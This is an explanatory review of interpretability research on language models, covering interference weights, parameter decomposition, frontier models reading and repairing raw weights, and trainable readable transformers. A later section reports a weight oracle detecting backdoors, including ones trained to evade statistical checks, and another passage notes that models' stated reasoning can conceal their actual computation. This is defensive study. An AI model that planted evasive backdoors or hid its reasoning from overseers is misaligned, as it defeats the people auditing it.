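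To test the first two kinds, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts such as "cup dog cup" and "dog cup cup". Both end in "cup", but the word plays the role of A in the first and B in the second. When they copied a head's output from one prompt to the other, the model shifted towards the answer for the pattern the output came from, as expected if the head passes on the word's role and not just the word. Removing the most important heads of any one kind quickly brought the probability of the right answer close to zero, while removing other heads from the same layers had little effect until nearly all were gone.

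Pinker and Prince objected that the 1986 network had no variable for a verb's stem. These heads come much closer to having one, since "copy the A" applies to any word that fills the role. But their outputs also contain some information about the particular words, so A and B are not completely abstract. The copying tests used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, and the evidence covers just two three-word patterns.

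In Li and Webb (2026), *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, smaller transformers learned the same patterns from scratch, using a partly different mechanism. They developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two kinds. Instead, they stored the two words of the unfinished example in separate parts of the vector, then rotated the vector to move the right word into the part that the output layer reads.

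To measure whether a model used an abstract role, Li and Webb swapped the average vector for A with the one for B and counted how often the answer changed to that of the other pattern. When the training data used only 100 different tokens, the answer changed 5% of the time when the model first learned the task. With 500 or more tokens, it changed nearly every time. With 100 tokens but ten patterns instead of two, it changed 95% of the time. The models trained on few tokens and two patterns could complete new examples even before much longer training led them to use abstract roles. Correct answers therefore don't show whether a model has a variable, even on a task designed to require one.

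## Reading the connections of small language models

Findings from a model's activations may hold only for the inputs researchers tried. The weights don't change between inputs, so a correct description of them would apply to every input, including those nobody has thought of, just as a rule in the plural program applies to every noun. Goodfire makes the related argument that methods based on activations record what goes into a layer and what comes out, but treat the weights in between as a black box. One of its researchers complained that such methods reveal a lot about the dataset and "not so much the computations", which is close to Thornton's objection to clusters in recurrent networks.

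### Virtual weights

Single weights are hard to interpret because most of them lead to or from one number in the residual stream, and that number usually has no meaning of its own. It is more informative to calculate how strongly one component affects another through the stream. Suppose the first component adds the vector d to the stream when it is active, and the second multiplies the stream by the vector r and adds up the products. The *virtual weight* between them is

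*w* = r · d

Take a made-up stream of only two numbers. The tokens New, Los and San add (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2) to it. The scores for York, Angeles and Francisco read it with (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (1, 1). The virtual weight from New to York is then 2 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 4. These are all nine:

| From | York | Angeles | Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Los | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| San | 2 | 2 | 4 |

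The right continuation has the highest score in every row, so this model completes all three names correctly. But New also has a link of 2 to Francisco, which does nothing useful. With only two numbers in the stream, the model can't avoid such links. The vector for San is the sum of the vectors for New and Los, so its row in the table is the sum of their rows. If New and Los both had 0 for Francisco, San would have 0 as well.

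Some connections between tokens in the table are meaningless, even though every token has an obvious meaning. The same is true of connections between features. A dictionary can separate features that overlap in the activations, but they still connect through a stream with far fewer numbers than there are features. Researchers call the resulting connections *interference weights* if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

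Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a network to pass 100 features through 20 numbers and then reproduce them. The only useful connections run from each feature to itself, and the rest are interference weights. In two copies of the network, trained from different random starting points, the useful connections were clearly positive, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a second toy network, with 128 features and 16 numbers, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, as they seem to do in real models, so researchers can't remove the interference just by ignoring small weights.

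A more reliable test is to remove each connection and see whether the predictions get worse, but the number of connections grows with the square of the number of features. The 30 million features that Ameisen and colleagues used for Claude 3.5 Haiku form about 450 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues say the main reason for tracing circuits one prompt at a time was to avoid interference weights.

### Interference in a trained transformer

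Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for such connections in a transformer small enough to test them. The model has one block with four attention heads, a stream of 256 numbers, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. They trained it on English text and code. They left out the steps that normally rescale the stream, so multiplying the matrices gives the exact virtual weights.

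They replaced the neurons with 4,096 features from a *transcoder*, a single-layer version of the network that supplied the features for circuit tracing. As in circuit tracing, an error term keeps the model's predictions unchanged. The connections fall into six groups:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to output score | 21.0 million |
| Current token or position to feature | 21.0 million |
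| Feature to output score | 16.8 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions, which set the attention | 104.9 million |
| Earlier token or position to output score, through a head | 83.9 million |
| Earlier token or position to feature, through a head | 83.9 million |

One of their examples is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" is to the output score for "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. This is strong evidence of interference in a real model, because both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens and nobody had to interpret a feature.

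Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Its *effectiveness* estimates how much removing it would change the model's predictions. For a connection to an output score, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ *w*² × average of *s*² *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *s* is the activation of the source, which is 1 for a token that is present, and *p* is the probability the model gives to the target. Suppose one connection has a weight of 3 and leads to a token with a probability of 0.0001, and another has a weight of 1 and leads to a token with a probability of 0.2. When their sources are present, they contribute 0.00045 and 0.08 to the average, so the connection with the smaller weight contributes almost 180 times as much.

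*Helpfulness* is the average rise in the model's loss when the weight is removed. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. For a token that is present, removing a connection changes the loss by

log(1 − *p*(1 − e^(−*w*))), plus *w* if the target is the next token

If a connection has a weight of 1 and the model's probability for the target is 0.2, removing the connection raises the loss by 0.865 when the target comes next and lowers it by 0.135 when it doesn't. The connection therefore reduces the average loss if the target comes next more than 13.5% of the time. Since "utions" never comes after "IN", removing the positive weight between them can only lower the loss.

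The "utions" connection is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the connections by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the top of the list contained only plausible endings in capitals.

### How many connections are interference?

There is no clear boundary between useful connections and interference, so the answer depends on the test. Turner and colleagues removed the least effective virtual weights and measured the loss on new text, which was 3.38 for the intact model:

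| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

By this test, about 70% of the connections do almost nothing. Helpfulness takes much longer to calculate, so it was estimated for a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens of text. About 48% were helpful on average and 13% had no effect at all. The rest were harmful on average, though many of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The helpful effects totaled about 13 times the harmful ones, and the most effective weights were helpful.

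Removing the interference doesn't leave a short list of rules. The 15% of virtual weights that remain in the last row of the table still number about 50 million, or 17 times as many as the model's parameters. Turner and colleagues estimate that 8 million could supply 90% of the total helpfulness, but this ignores how connections interact when many others are missing. They suspect that the model would look simpler in other units, such as parts of speech instead of single tokens. (Other researchers train networks with few non-zero weights from the start.)

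Some individual features did become easier to understand. One feature fires on line breaks in program code, yet its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. These weights are misleading because position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Attention to tokens such as "public" activates the feature in code, and strong negative weights, which are among the most effective, stop it from firing on white space other than line breaks. This is close to a written rule, "if the token is a line break and the earlier text looks like code, turn the feature on".

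Sorting weights by effectiveness doesn't always work so well. For a feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words, the largest raw weights lead to Arabic tokens. Sorting moved these weights down the list but left other harmful weights among the helpful ones.

Both scores also depend on the text used to calculate them. A connection that has no effect on ordinary text may matter on an unusual input. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They think safety research can probably ignore interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced. Filtering the weights therefore removes part of the reason for studying them, since the filtered description may not hold for every input.

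### Splitting the weight matrices into parts

Virtual weights depend on which components researchers choose to connect. In *parameter decomposition*, they look for the components in the weights themselves, by writing each matrix as a sum of simple parts of which the network needs only a few on any input. In the versions used for language models, each part reads one direction and writes another. For example, the matrix with rows (4, −2) and (3, 1) is the sum of these two parts:

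| Part | Reads | Writes | Rows of its matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 1), (2, 2) |
| B | (1, −1) | (3, 1) | (3, −3), (1, −1) |

For the input (1, 1), part B computes 1 − 1 = 0 and adds nothing, so the output (2, 4) comes from A alone. For (1, −1), the output (6, 2) comes from B alone. Each part works like the instruction "if the input contains this direction, add that one to the output", although every weight in the full matrix combines both parts.

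Many other pairs of parts add up to the same matrix, so the method needs a way to choose among them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three requirements. The parts should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any input, and each part should be as simple as possible. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried the first version of the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms were known. That version recovered most of the mechanisms, even where a network performed more computations than it had neurons. But it needed a lot of tuning, and some parts still mixed several mechanisms.

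Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a small language model. They train a second network to estimate the importance *g* of each part at every token, from 0 to 1. During training, they multiply each part by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength. A part with an importance of 0 can have any strength up to that, and the predictions should stay the same whatever it is. Training minimises a weighted sum of five quantities:

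1. The change in the predictions when a search procedure picks values of *r* that do as much damage as possible.
2. The change in the predictions when the values of *r* are random.
3. The total importance of the parts, so that few count as important.
4. An extra penalty on parts that are important often, which favours two specialised parts over one part with two jobs.
5. The squared difference between the original matrices and the sum of the parts.

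The search for damaging values is the main addition to the 2025 version. Suppose one part raises a token's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together would not reveal that they matter. Removing either one alone shifts the score by 5.

### Results on a language model

The model has four blocks and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into parts, but not the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores. They allowed up to 38,912 parts, and training used about 10,000, of which 205 on average are important at any one token. The number of parts in use hardly changed when they varied the limit from half to four times this size, which is good evidence that the number reflects the model and not just the settings of the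 method. Transcoders, by contrast, kept adding features as their dictionaries grew.

How well the parts reproduce the model depends on what happens to the unimportant ones:

| Version of the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 |
| Unimportant parts removed | 2.94 |

The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. A short search for damaging combinations of unimportant parts changed the predictions noticeably, and a search of 160 steps or more ruined them. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a description has to withstand every such search, because an unrestricted search can add up tiny effects from many of these parts and would sometimes rule out descriptions that seem valid. But they can't say how resistant a description needs to be.

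The difference matters when they try to explain a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for a small set of parts that could produce this word, once by simply removing the others and once with the damaging search:

| Parts kept | "her" with the others removed | "her" with the most damaging strengths found |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
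| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Four of the six parts carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. Removing one of the first four from the full model changes its top prediction to "his", which supports that part of the explanation. But the six parts give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, because they leave out parts that affect competing words. The set of 150 parts is also incomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same weakness, since few researchers search for damaging combinations.

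### Parts as rules

Some of the parts come close to rules. In the second attention layer, one part of the query matrix responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", and one part of the key matrix responds to "it". Together they make the model attend from the verb back to "it". The two parts act mainly in one head and more weakly in another, so someone studying one head at a time could miss part of the mechanism. The rule is cruder than English grammar, because the parts often connect a verb with an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

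Neither part is a rule by itself. The query part responds to most linking verbs but usually affects the predictions only if a word such as "it" or "there" came earlier, so the direction it reads gives only half of the condition. To find out when a part matters, researchers rely on the network that estimates importance. Judging by its published dimensions, this network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain, and nobody has made its weights readable.

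Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one part by hand. In the third feed-forward layer, they found six parts that respond to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and to little else. They changed the output of one of these parts to raise the score of "o", so that the model completes emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked as predicted but had side effects on other text. Conventional fine-tuning with 947 examples worked better. Fine-tuning with only ten examples caused less disturbance than the manual edit near the emoticons, but did worse across the rest of the text. The researchers chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to them, so this is a favourable case for manual editing.

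The descriptions of the parts are less exact than their locations. A language model wrote most of the labels from up to 30 examples each, and some parts have no single meaning. For example, one of the four parts that carry gender responds to female names and to some scientific text. A deeper difficulty is that some weights may be hard to divide into parts. Olah and colleagues describe a network that must double two features and stores both in one number, one as positive values and the other as negative values. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, and there is no obvious way to divide it into one part for each.

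### Obstacles to larger models

Llama 3.1 405B has about 6,000 times as many parameters as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues split. Their method needs the importance network as well as the model, and several of its settings take extensive tuning. Deeper models may also need longer searches for damaging combinations at every step of training. Turner and colleagues' scores are also hard to scale, since measuring helpfulness was practical for only a sample of connections even in a model with one block.

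More computing power would not be enough to turn the parts into a readable program. Parts affect one another through the residual stream, so Turner and colleagues expect interference among them as well. Bushnaq and colleagues' graphs show how strongly one part influences another on a particular prompt, but not how that influence changes with the input. Nobody could calculate the model's next word from such a graph without running the model.

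## Frontier models that read raw weights

To split up the weights of a small language model, Bushnaq and colleagues had to train a second network several times its size. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), at MIT, tried a much simpler method in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post from November. They printed a network's weights as rows of numbers and asked GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, what the network did. They also had Astra repair networks and write new ones without training them. They called all of this *weight-space programming*.

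### What Astra could name

| Networks | Question | Correct | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that play simple video games, about 17,000 weights each | Which game? | 4 of 4 | None |
| Three that generate images, 23,824 weights each | Which shape? | 3 of 3 | None |
| Middle blocks of three character-level language models, 7.2 million weights each | Which training language? | 6 of 6 | Python |
| The same three models | Which heads copy? | All heads, in all three | Python |
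| Pairs of fine-tuned Gemma models, 270 million weights each | Which one is sycophantic? | 0 of 4 | Python |
| The same pairs | The same question | 3 of 3 | Python and attention patterns |

A copying head helps a model complete repeated text. If "map" appears early in a text and "ma" appears later, the head attends from the second "a" back to the "p" that followed the first "a", and raises the score of "p". A sycophantic model agrees with whatever answer the user suggests.

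Astra read weights without tools only in the first two rows and in one repair task, and the largest network it read this way had 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model, Astra could write Python programs to analyse the weights, as Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*.

The game networks are also easier to understand than one might expect of 17,000 numbers. Each game takes place on a 10×10 grid with five channels, which the prompt labels by role, such as "agent" or "moving objects". Every input unit stands for one channel in one cell. A localist code like this would have made the plural network's weights almost readable.

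Goedecke (2026) makes the point with three lines of Python in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*. Each input unit has 32 outgoing weights, and the code combines them into one number:

strength = √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*₃₂²)

Plotting these strengths on the grid gives a heatmap for each channel. For Breakout, the agent channel shows a horizontal line at the bottom, where the paddle moves. For Pac-Man, the moving objects trace the maze. Goedecke thinks anyone could recognise at least three of the four games this way. Goedecke already knew the answers, which makes this claim hard to judge, and one reader disagreed. The heatmaps do show that much of the information is in the first layer.

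In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) gave the same prompts to a smaller, open model, which correctly named Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout after 46 to 65 minutes on each. The image generators have a similar weakness in their output layer. This layer connects each hidden unit to the pixels, so a unit's outgoing weights already form a rough picture.

Maier (2026) sorts the experiments in *Weight-Space Programming* by the strength of their evidence. The repairs and the newly written networks count as measured, because Takehi and colleagues scored them over many trials and released complete logs. Most of the reading results rest on three to six answers. Astra chose the training languages from three candidates with a confidence of only 0.48 to 0.62. The best evidence of reading is Astra's list of copying heads, which Takehi and colleagues could compare with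 measurements.

The measured results are impressive, but they show less about reading weights. After Astra changed 3.5% of the weights in a network that drives a car, the car went from never clearing a ramp to clearing it in all 1,024 test runs. A Breakout network that Astra wrote from scratch scored 517 points, against 25 for one trained for 500 million steps. But Astra had first designed a program that works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, and then translated it into weights. It therefore already knew the rule in those weights, which a reader of a trained network has to find without a design to work from.

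### The same questions for Claude

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on newly trained networks. Kundu wrote the grading rules before each experiment began and usually made three to five attempts per network. Ten networks had random weights and no training, and Claude correctly identified all ten as untrained. A model that always guesses a likely task would have named one for these too.

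On trained networks the results varied a lot:

| Task | Correct attempts | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the Atari game | 14 of 20 | Breakout |
| Name the control task, first version | 7 of 20 | LunarLander |
| Name the control task, second version | 6 of 20 | Another benchmark |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 9 of 15 | Handwritten digits |
| Name the training language | 5 of 15 | English |
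| Include the measured copying head | 15 of 15 | – |
| Pick the sycophantic model | 6 of 6 | – |

Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, so its five correct answers are no evidence that it read the language from the weights. Those five runs used the English model, and the other ten used models that had learned Python code or Japanese in Roman letters.

Claude found the copying heads with a method published in 2021, which the prompt didn't suggest. A copying head depends on an earlier head that records, at each position, which character came just before. The copying head can then search for a position whose previous character matches the current one. Claude multiplied the matrices of pairs of heads together, much as researchers calculate virtual weights, and looked for pairs that fit this pattern. Every head it named had a higher measured copying score than every head it left out. It also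 named some heads with low scores, so only its list for the Japanese model was exact.

### Recognised structure and expected data

Kundu concludes that Claude can read structure it recognises, but relies on its expectations when asked what data a network learned from. This difference makes sense because Claude can use a known calculation to check whether an attention head copies in any model, but has no known calculation for telling from a language model's middle blocks that it learned from Python.

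Claude sometimes had useful evidence but dismissed it. It estimated that the Python model distinguished about 75 to 100 characters, compared with 26 to 38 for the other two. The higher count suggested source code, which uses many more symbols than ordinary prose, but Claude decided the count was too gradual for code.

The same habit appeared in the control tasks. Kundu added unused inputs and outputs so that networks for four different tasks would have the same shape. The first version accidentally had the shape of LunarLander, a standard spacecraft-landing benchmark, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 runs. The second version accidentally matched another benchmark, and Claude named that one in 21 of 28 runs.

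In the seven remaining runs, Claude identified some inputs as possibly unused and was right every time. Training never changes the weights from an input that is always zero, so they keep their initial pattern. In one run, Claude used this pattern to count six working inputs and correctly named the task as Acrobot, which has a swinging two-part arm.

Claude's recall also helped with the Atari games. The networks received the console's 128 bytes of memory as input, and Claude correctly picked out the bytes with the largest weights. To identify Pong or Breakout from those bytes, it relied on published lists of what each byte means. It had no list that fitted Ms. Pac-Man and failed on that game in all five attempts.

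Claude did better than Astra on sycophancy, but may have had an easier task. Kundu supplied the vocabulary and the matrix that turns vectors into scores, which let Claude calculate how strongly each head copies answer labels such as A or B. One model in each pair had late heads that copied labels much more strongly, as a model that repeats the user's choice would need to. With only three pairs, guessing would get all of them right one time in eight.

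Newer models may be better at reading raw weights. In a commentary on *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Downes (2026) quotes its writer, Lex Toumbourou, as saying that Claude Fable 5.2 did much better than Opus 5.5 in a separate set of exercises.

### One fault, several repairs

The result that attracted the most attention concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, mostly because the model repeated itself. In Kundu's tests, every answer that finished was correct, so a repair only had to make the model stop.

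Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the weights, Python and 50 batches of test runs. According to Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, the prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem. Barry (2026) reconstructs the repair from Astra's logs in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*:

1. Astra wrote four short passages of reasoning and a looping version of each. It ran the model on all eight and subtracted the average residual stream of the normal passages from that of the looping ones. Scaled to length 1, the difference is the loop direction u.
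2. For each feed-forward neuron *j*, Astra calculated u · w*ⱼ*, which measures how far w*ⱼ*, the vector that the neuron adds to the stream, points towards looping.
3. It then changed the vectors by

w*ⱼ* → w*ⱼ* − α(u · w*ⱼ*)u

If a neuron's vector has a component of 0.2 along u, α = 1 reduces it to 0, and α = 6 turns it into −1, so that the neuron pushes the model away from looping. With α = 1 for every neuron in layers 15 and 19, accuracy on practice problems rose from about 9% to 33%, while using a random direction instead of u gave only 12.5%. Astra settled on α = 6 for 64 neurons in each layer. This changed 0.016% of the model's weights and raised its MATH-500 score from 7.9% to 48.1%.

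Goedecke argues that a competent researcher would have done the same, and Wang and colleagues show that the edit is a special case of activation steering. Both objections to novelty are convincing, but neither makes the repair less effective.

Barry replaces most of Astra's search with a linear program, a standard optimisation method. Astra's edit gives each neuron a number *vⱼ*, and at every token it adds (v · h)u to the stream, where h lists the neurons' activations. A good v makes v · h clearly negative on looping tokens and nearly zero on productive ones. The program minimises Σ|*vⱼ*| under these conditions, which tends to leave most neurons unchanged. Suppose two neurons have activations of 2 and 1 on a looping token, and 0 and 1 on a productive one. Then v = (−0.5, 0) gives −1 and 0, so only the first neuron has to change.

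Two runs of about a minute each replaced an eight-hour search, and the new edit needed only eight neurons per layer. When Barry also found the direction automatically, with a simple detector for repeated text, the model still scored 47.8%.

Claude repaired the same model in a different place. It multiplied the values that produce the output scores by 0.68, lowered the scores of words such as "Wait", and raised the score of the marker that ends the reasoning. The scaling has the same effect as raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, from 0.6 to about 0.88. It also strengthens a penalty on words the model has already used. Kundu tested the scaling alone and got 20.9%, so it accounts for about a quarter of the gain.

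In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) added a comparison with ordinary training. Training only the weights with the largest gradients for a few minutes on the model's own correct answers mainly shifted three nearly constant values in the first layers.

| Repair | Place | Weights changed | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Layers 15 and 19 | 131,072 | 48.1% |
| Barry, with Astra's direction | Layers 15 and 19 | 16,291 | 51.7% |
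| Claude, with 50 batches | Output scores | 6,144 | 58.1% |
| Syed | Mainly the first three layers | Up to 139,750 | 45.6–45.7% |

Small differences in the table mean little, since Astra's edit scored 50.9% when Barry tested it and 52.1% when Syed did. Each project also made only one or a few edits. But combining Astra's edit with a weaker version of Syed's scored 62.2%, which suggests that the two edits don't do exactly the same thing. Kundu found that the model's activations during looping differ from normal ones in a direction almost at right angles to the directions Claude edited.

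A successful repair therefore proves only that the edited weights can affect the looping. The repairer may not have found the cause, because weights in at least three parts of the model can have this effect. Neither Astra nor Claude could improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops.

### A model trained to read weights

Astra and Claude had no special training for reading weights. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to do so. It reads tiny transformers with about 2,000 parameters, and it receives their weights as vectors instead of printed digits.

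Kabra and colleagues first taught the model to predict a transformer's output from its weights. When it had to compute a whole feed-forward layer at once, its accuracy stalled at 45%. Ignoring the layer's weights gives 45.1%, so the model had learned a shortcut that didn't use them. Accuracy reached 99% only after the researchers split the calculation into five steps and used ordinary code for the operations between them.

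They then trained a version to answer questions such as whether a network has dead neurons, using about 4,400 networks with deliberate but harmless defects. The test was to detect backdoors, which make a network give an attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain trigger token appears. The model had seen no backdoors in training. The scores below are the chance that a network with a backdoor looks more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is guessing:

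| Backdoor | Hand-designed statistic | Weight oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| The same, trained to evade statistical checks | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Trigger in first position, but much weaker | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The statistic works well on the attack it suits but fails on others, while the oracle does fairly well on all four. In a separate test on the first type of attack alone, the oracle scored 0.93. It caught 94% of the backdoors but flagged 20% of the clean networks. If 10 networks in 1,000 had backdoors, it would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag 198 clean networks.

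Kabra and colleagues admit that their oracle detects statistical signs of a backdoor rather than its mechanism. Starting from the model that had learned to simulate transformers even lowered the overall score from 0.81 to 0.73. An auditor could use the oracle to decide which networks to examine first, but would still have to find out what any backdoor does.

### Checking an AI's reading

When Astra answers "Breakout", people learn what a network is for but not how it chooses a move. Astra is itself a network whose weights nobody can read. People can come to understand a network from an AI's reading of it only if that reading includes a claim they can follow and test themselves.

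The model's own account of its reasoning is a poor substitute. When Claude added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, but its circuit worked differently. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave Astra the colour values of an image as a plain list of numbers, without the image's width or height. Without running code, Astra correctly guessed that it was a playing card, probably the jack of spades. Eam and Skye worry that models can do a good deal of computation that their written reasoning doesn't reveal.

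Measurements are a better check. Kundu ran the character models on repeated random text to find out which heads copy, and could then check Claude's list without relying on its explanation. The same kind of check exposed a weakness in the sycophancy results. The heads Claude named from the weights alone failed a test of whether they attend to the user's suggestion, while those it named after seeing attention patterns ranked first or second out of 72. But Claude had claimed that the first group copy labels, and Kundu didn't test this by removing them.

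Networks whose correct answer is an unlikely one are also useful, since only the Python and Japanese models revealed that "English" was a guess.

The loop direction is the clearest case of an AI's finding that people can use without the AI. Barry could write Astra's edit as one direction and one number per neuron, recalculate both, and come close to the edit's scores while changing about an eighth as many weights. The direction has a location and a formula, and changing it has the predicted effect. But the finding covers only one fault, and the formula doesn't explain why Qwen starts to loop.

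## Language models trained so that their rules can be read

A person or AI reading a finished network has to work with weights that training could arrange in any way. The alternative is to restrict training so that people can read the resulting network.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that courts and hospitals should use only models whose rules can be read, wherever possible. An explanation of an unreadable model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten. Even when they agree closely, the second model may use different information from the first. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Their model depended on race, and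 they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin points out that age and criminal history correlate with race, so COMPAS could produce such scores without using race at all.

Three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. Rudin therefore calls it a myth that more accurate models are always harder to read. But the argument is strongest for tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as age. Text has no such columns, so the COMPAS example is little help in judging whether a readable language model can perform as well as an ordinary one.

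### Compiling rules into weights

Transformers can hold readable rules. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. In RASP, the *select* operation marks which positions each position should read from, and *aggregate* averages the values at those positions. The compiler implements the two together as an attention head, and implements operations on a single position as feed-forward layers.

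One of their programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are x. For the text "xacx", a feed-forward layer writes 1 for each x and 0 for any other token, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. A head then averages the values up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled model's residual stream has 14 numbers, 12 for the input and one for each of the program's two variables, so anyone can look up where a variable is.

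This lets researchers test extraction methods against a known answer. The test may be too easy, because trained networks rarely store each variable separately. Lindner and colleagues also compressed compiled models into a smaller residual stream, which made the less important variables overlap.

### Transformer Programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, worked in the opposite direction. They trained transformers under restrictions that let a converter turn the result into an equivalent Python program:

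- The residual stream consists of named variables, such as the token and its position. Each component adds a new variable and leaves the old ones alone.
- Each head uses one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. For every value of the query, it looks for exactly one value of the key.
- The head copies from the nearest match, or from the start of the text if nothing matches.
- Feed-forward layers are lookup tables.

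A head either reads a variable or doesn't, and training can't adjust such a choice in small steps. So during training each option *k* has a score φ*ₖ*, and the head reads a mixture in which the share of option *k* is

p*ₖ* = e^(φ*ₖ*/T) / Σ*ⱼ* e^(φ*ⱼ*/T)

With scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 3 gives shares of 58% and 42%, while a temperature of 0.01 gives almost 100% to the higher score. Training adds random noise to the scores and gradually lowers the temperature. The converter keeps the highest-scoring option for each choice.

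In one task, the input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the model has to output the number that followed this letter earlier. For "a1b2b2a" the answer is 1. The trained program has two heads, which amount to these rules:

1. At each position, copy the token just before it.
2. For a letter, find the nearest position that copied the same letter, and output the token there.

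| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| Copied by rule 1 | start | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

The last "a" matches position 2, where the token is 1. Claude looked for the same arrangement of heads in the character-level models, but here it can be read in the code.

The program got every test example right. In Python, rule 1 is a list of cases, and the case for position 9 copies from position 0 when it should copy from position 8. A reader can spot this error and see that it is harmless, because inputs have at most ten tokens and no later position reads from position 9. Deleting the case for "b" in rule 2 would stop the program from finding numbers after "b" without affecting the other letters.

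Programs for harder tasks are less tidy. One that sorts short lists is about 300 lines long. One of its heads attends to a 1 when filling the first places of the answer and to a 4 when filling later ones. This is more like the heuristics that language models use for arithmetic than a general sorting rule.

Friedman and colleagues report accuracy above 99% on five of seven such tasks, with inputs of at most 16 tokens. Ordinary transformers did better on most of these tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. On real text, a Transformer Program labelled names in news articles with an F1 score of 76.1, against 70.5 for an ordinary transformer. The ordinary transformer was a weak baseline, since always choosing each word's most common label scored 66.2.

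### Correct counts and wrong answers

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) retested the method and counted an answer as correct only if every token was right. When ranking symbols by how often they occur, a program that got 83% of tokens right got only 16% of complete answers right. For adding one- or two-digit numbers, the figures were 75% and 3%.

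One of the ranking program's mistakes was on the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4. The answer should be 4, 3, 1, but the program gave 4, 4, 1. The code correctly counts four 4s. The trouble comes in the final step, which still adds up learned weights. These are the scores for the second place:

| Contribution | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except this count | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
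| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The count lowers the score of the right answer more than that of the wrong one. The rule is readable and does what it appears to do, but a reader has to do the arithmetic to know what the program will answer, as with the four-weight plural network. The program has over 2,000 lines. Lee and colleagues could explain individual mistakes but did not recover the whole ranking method.

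The code was more useful in a counting task. One program had a perfect test score but answered 6 when given seven 4s. The code shows that the program counts seven 4s but has no label for 7, because no training example needed one. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five models, which then answered all 335,922 possible inputs correctly. Running every input would have exposed the mistake in any network this small, but the code also revealed the cause.

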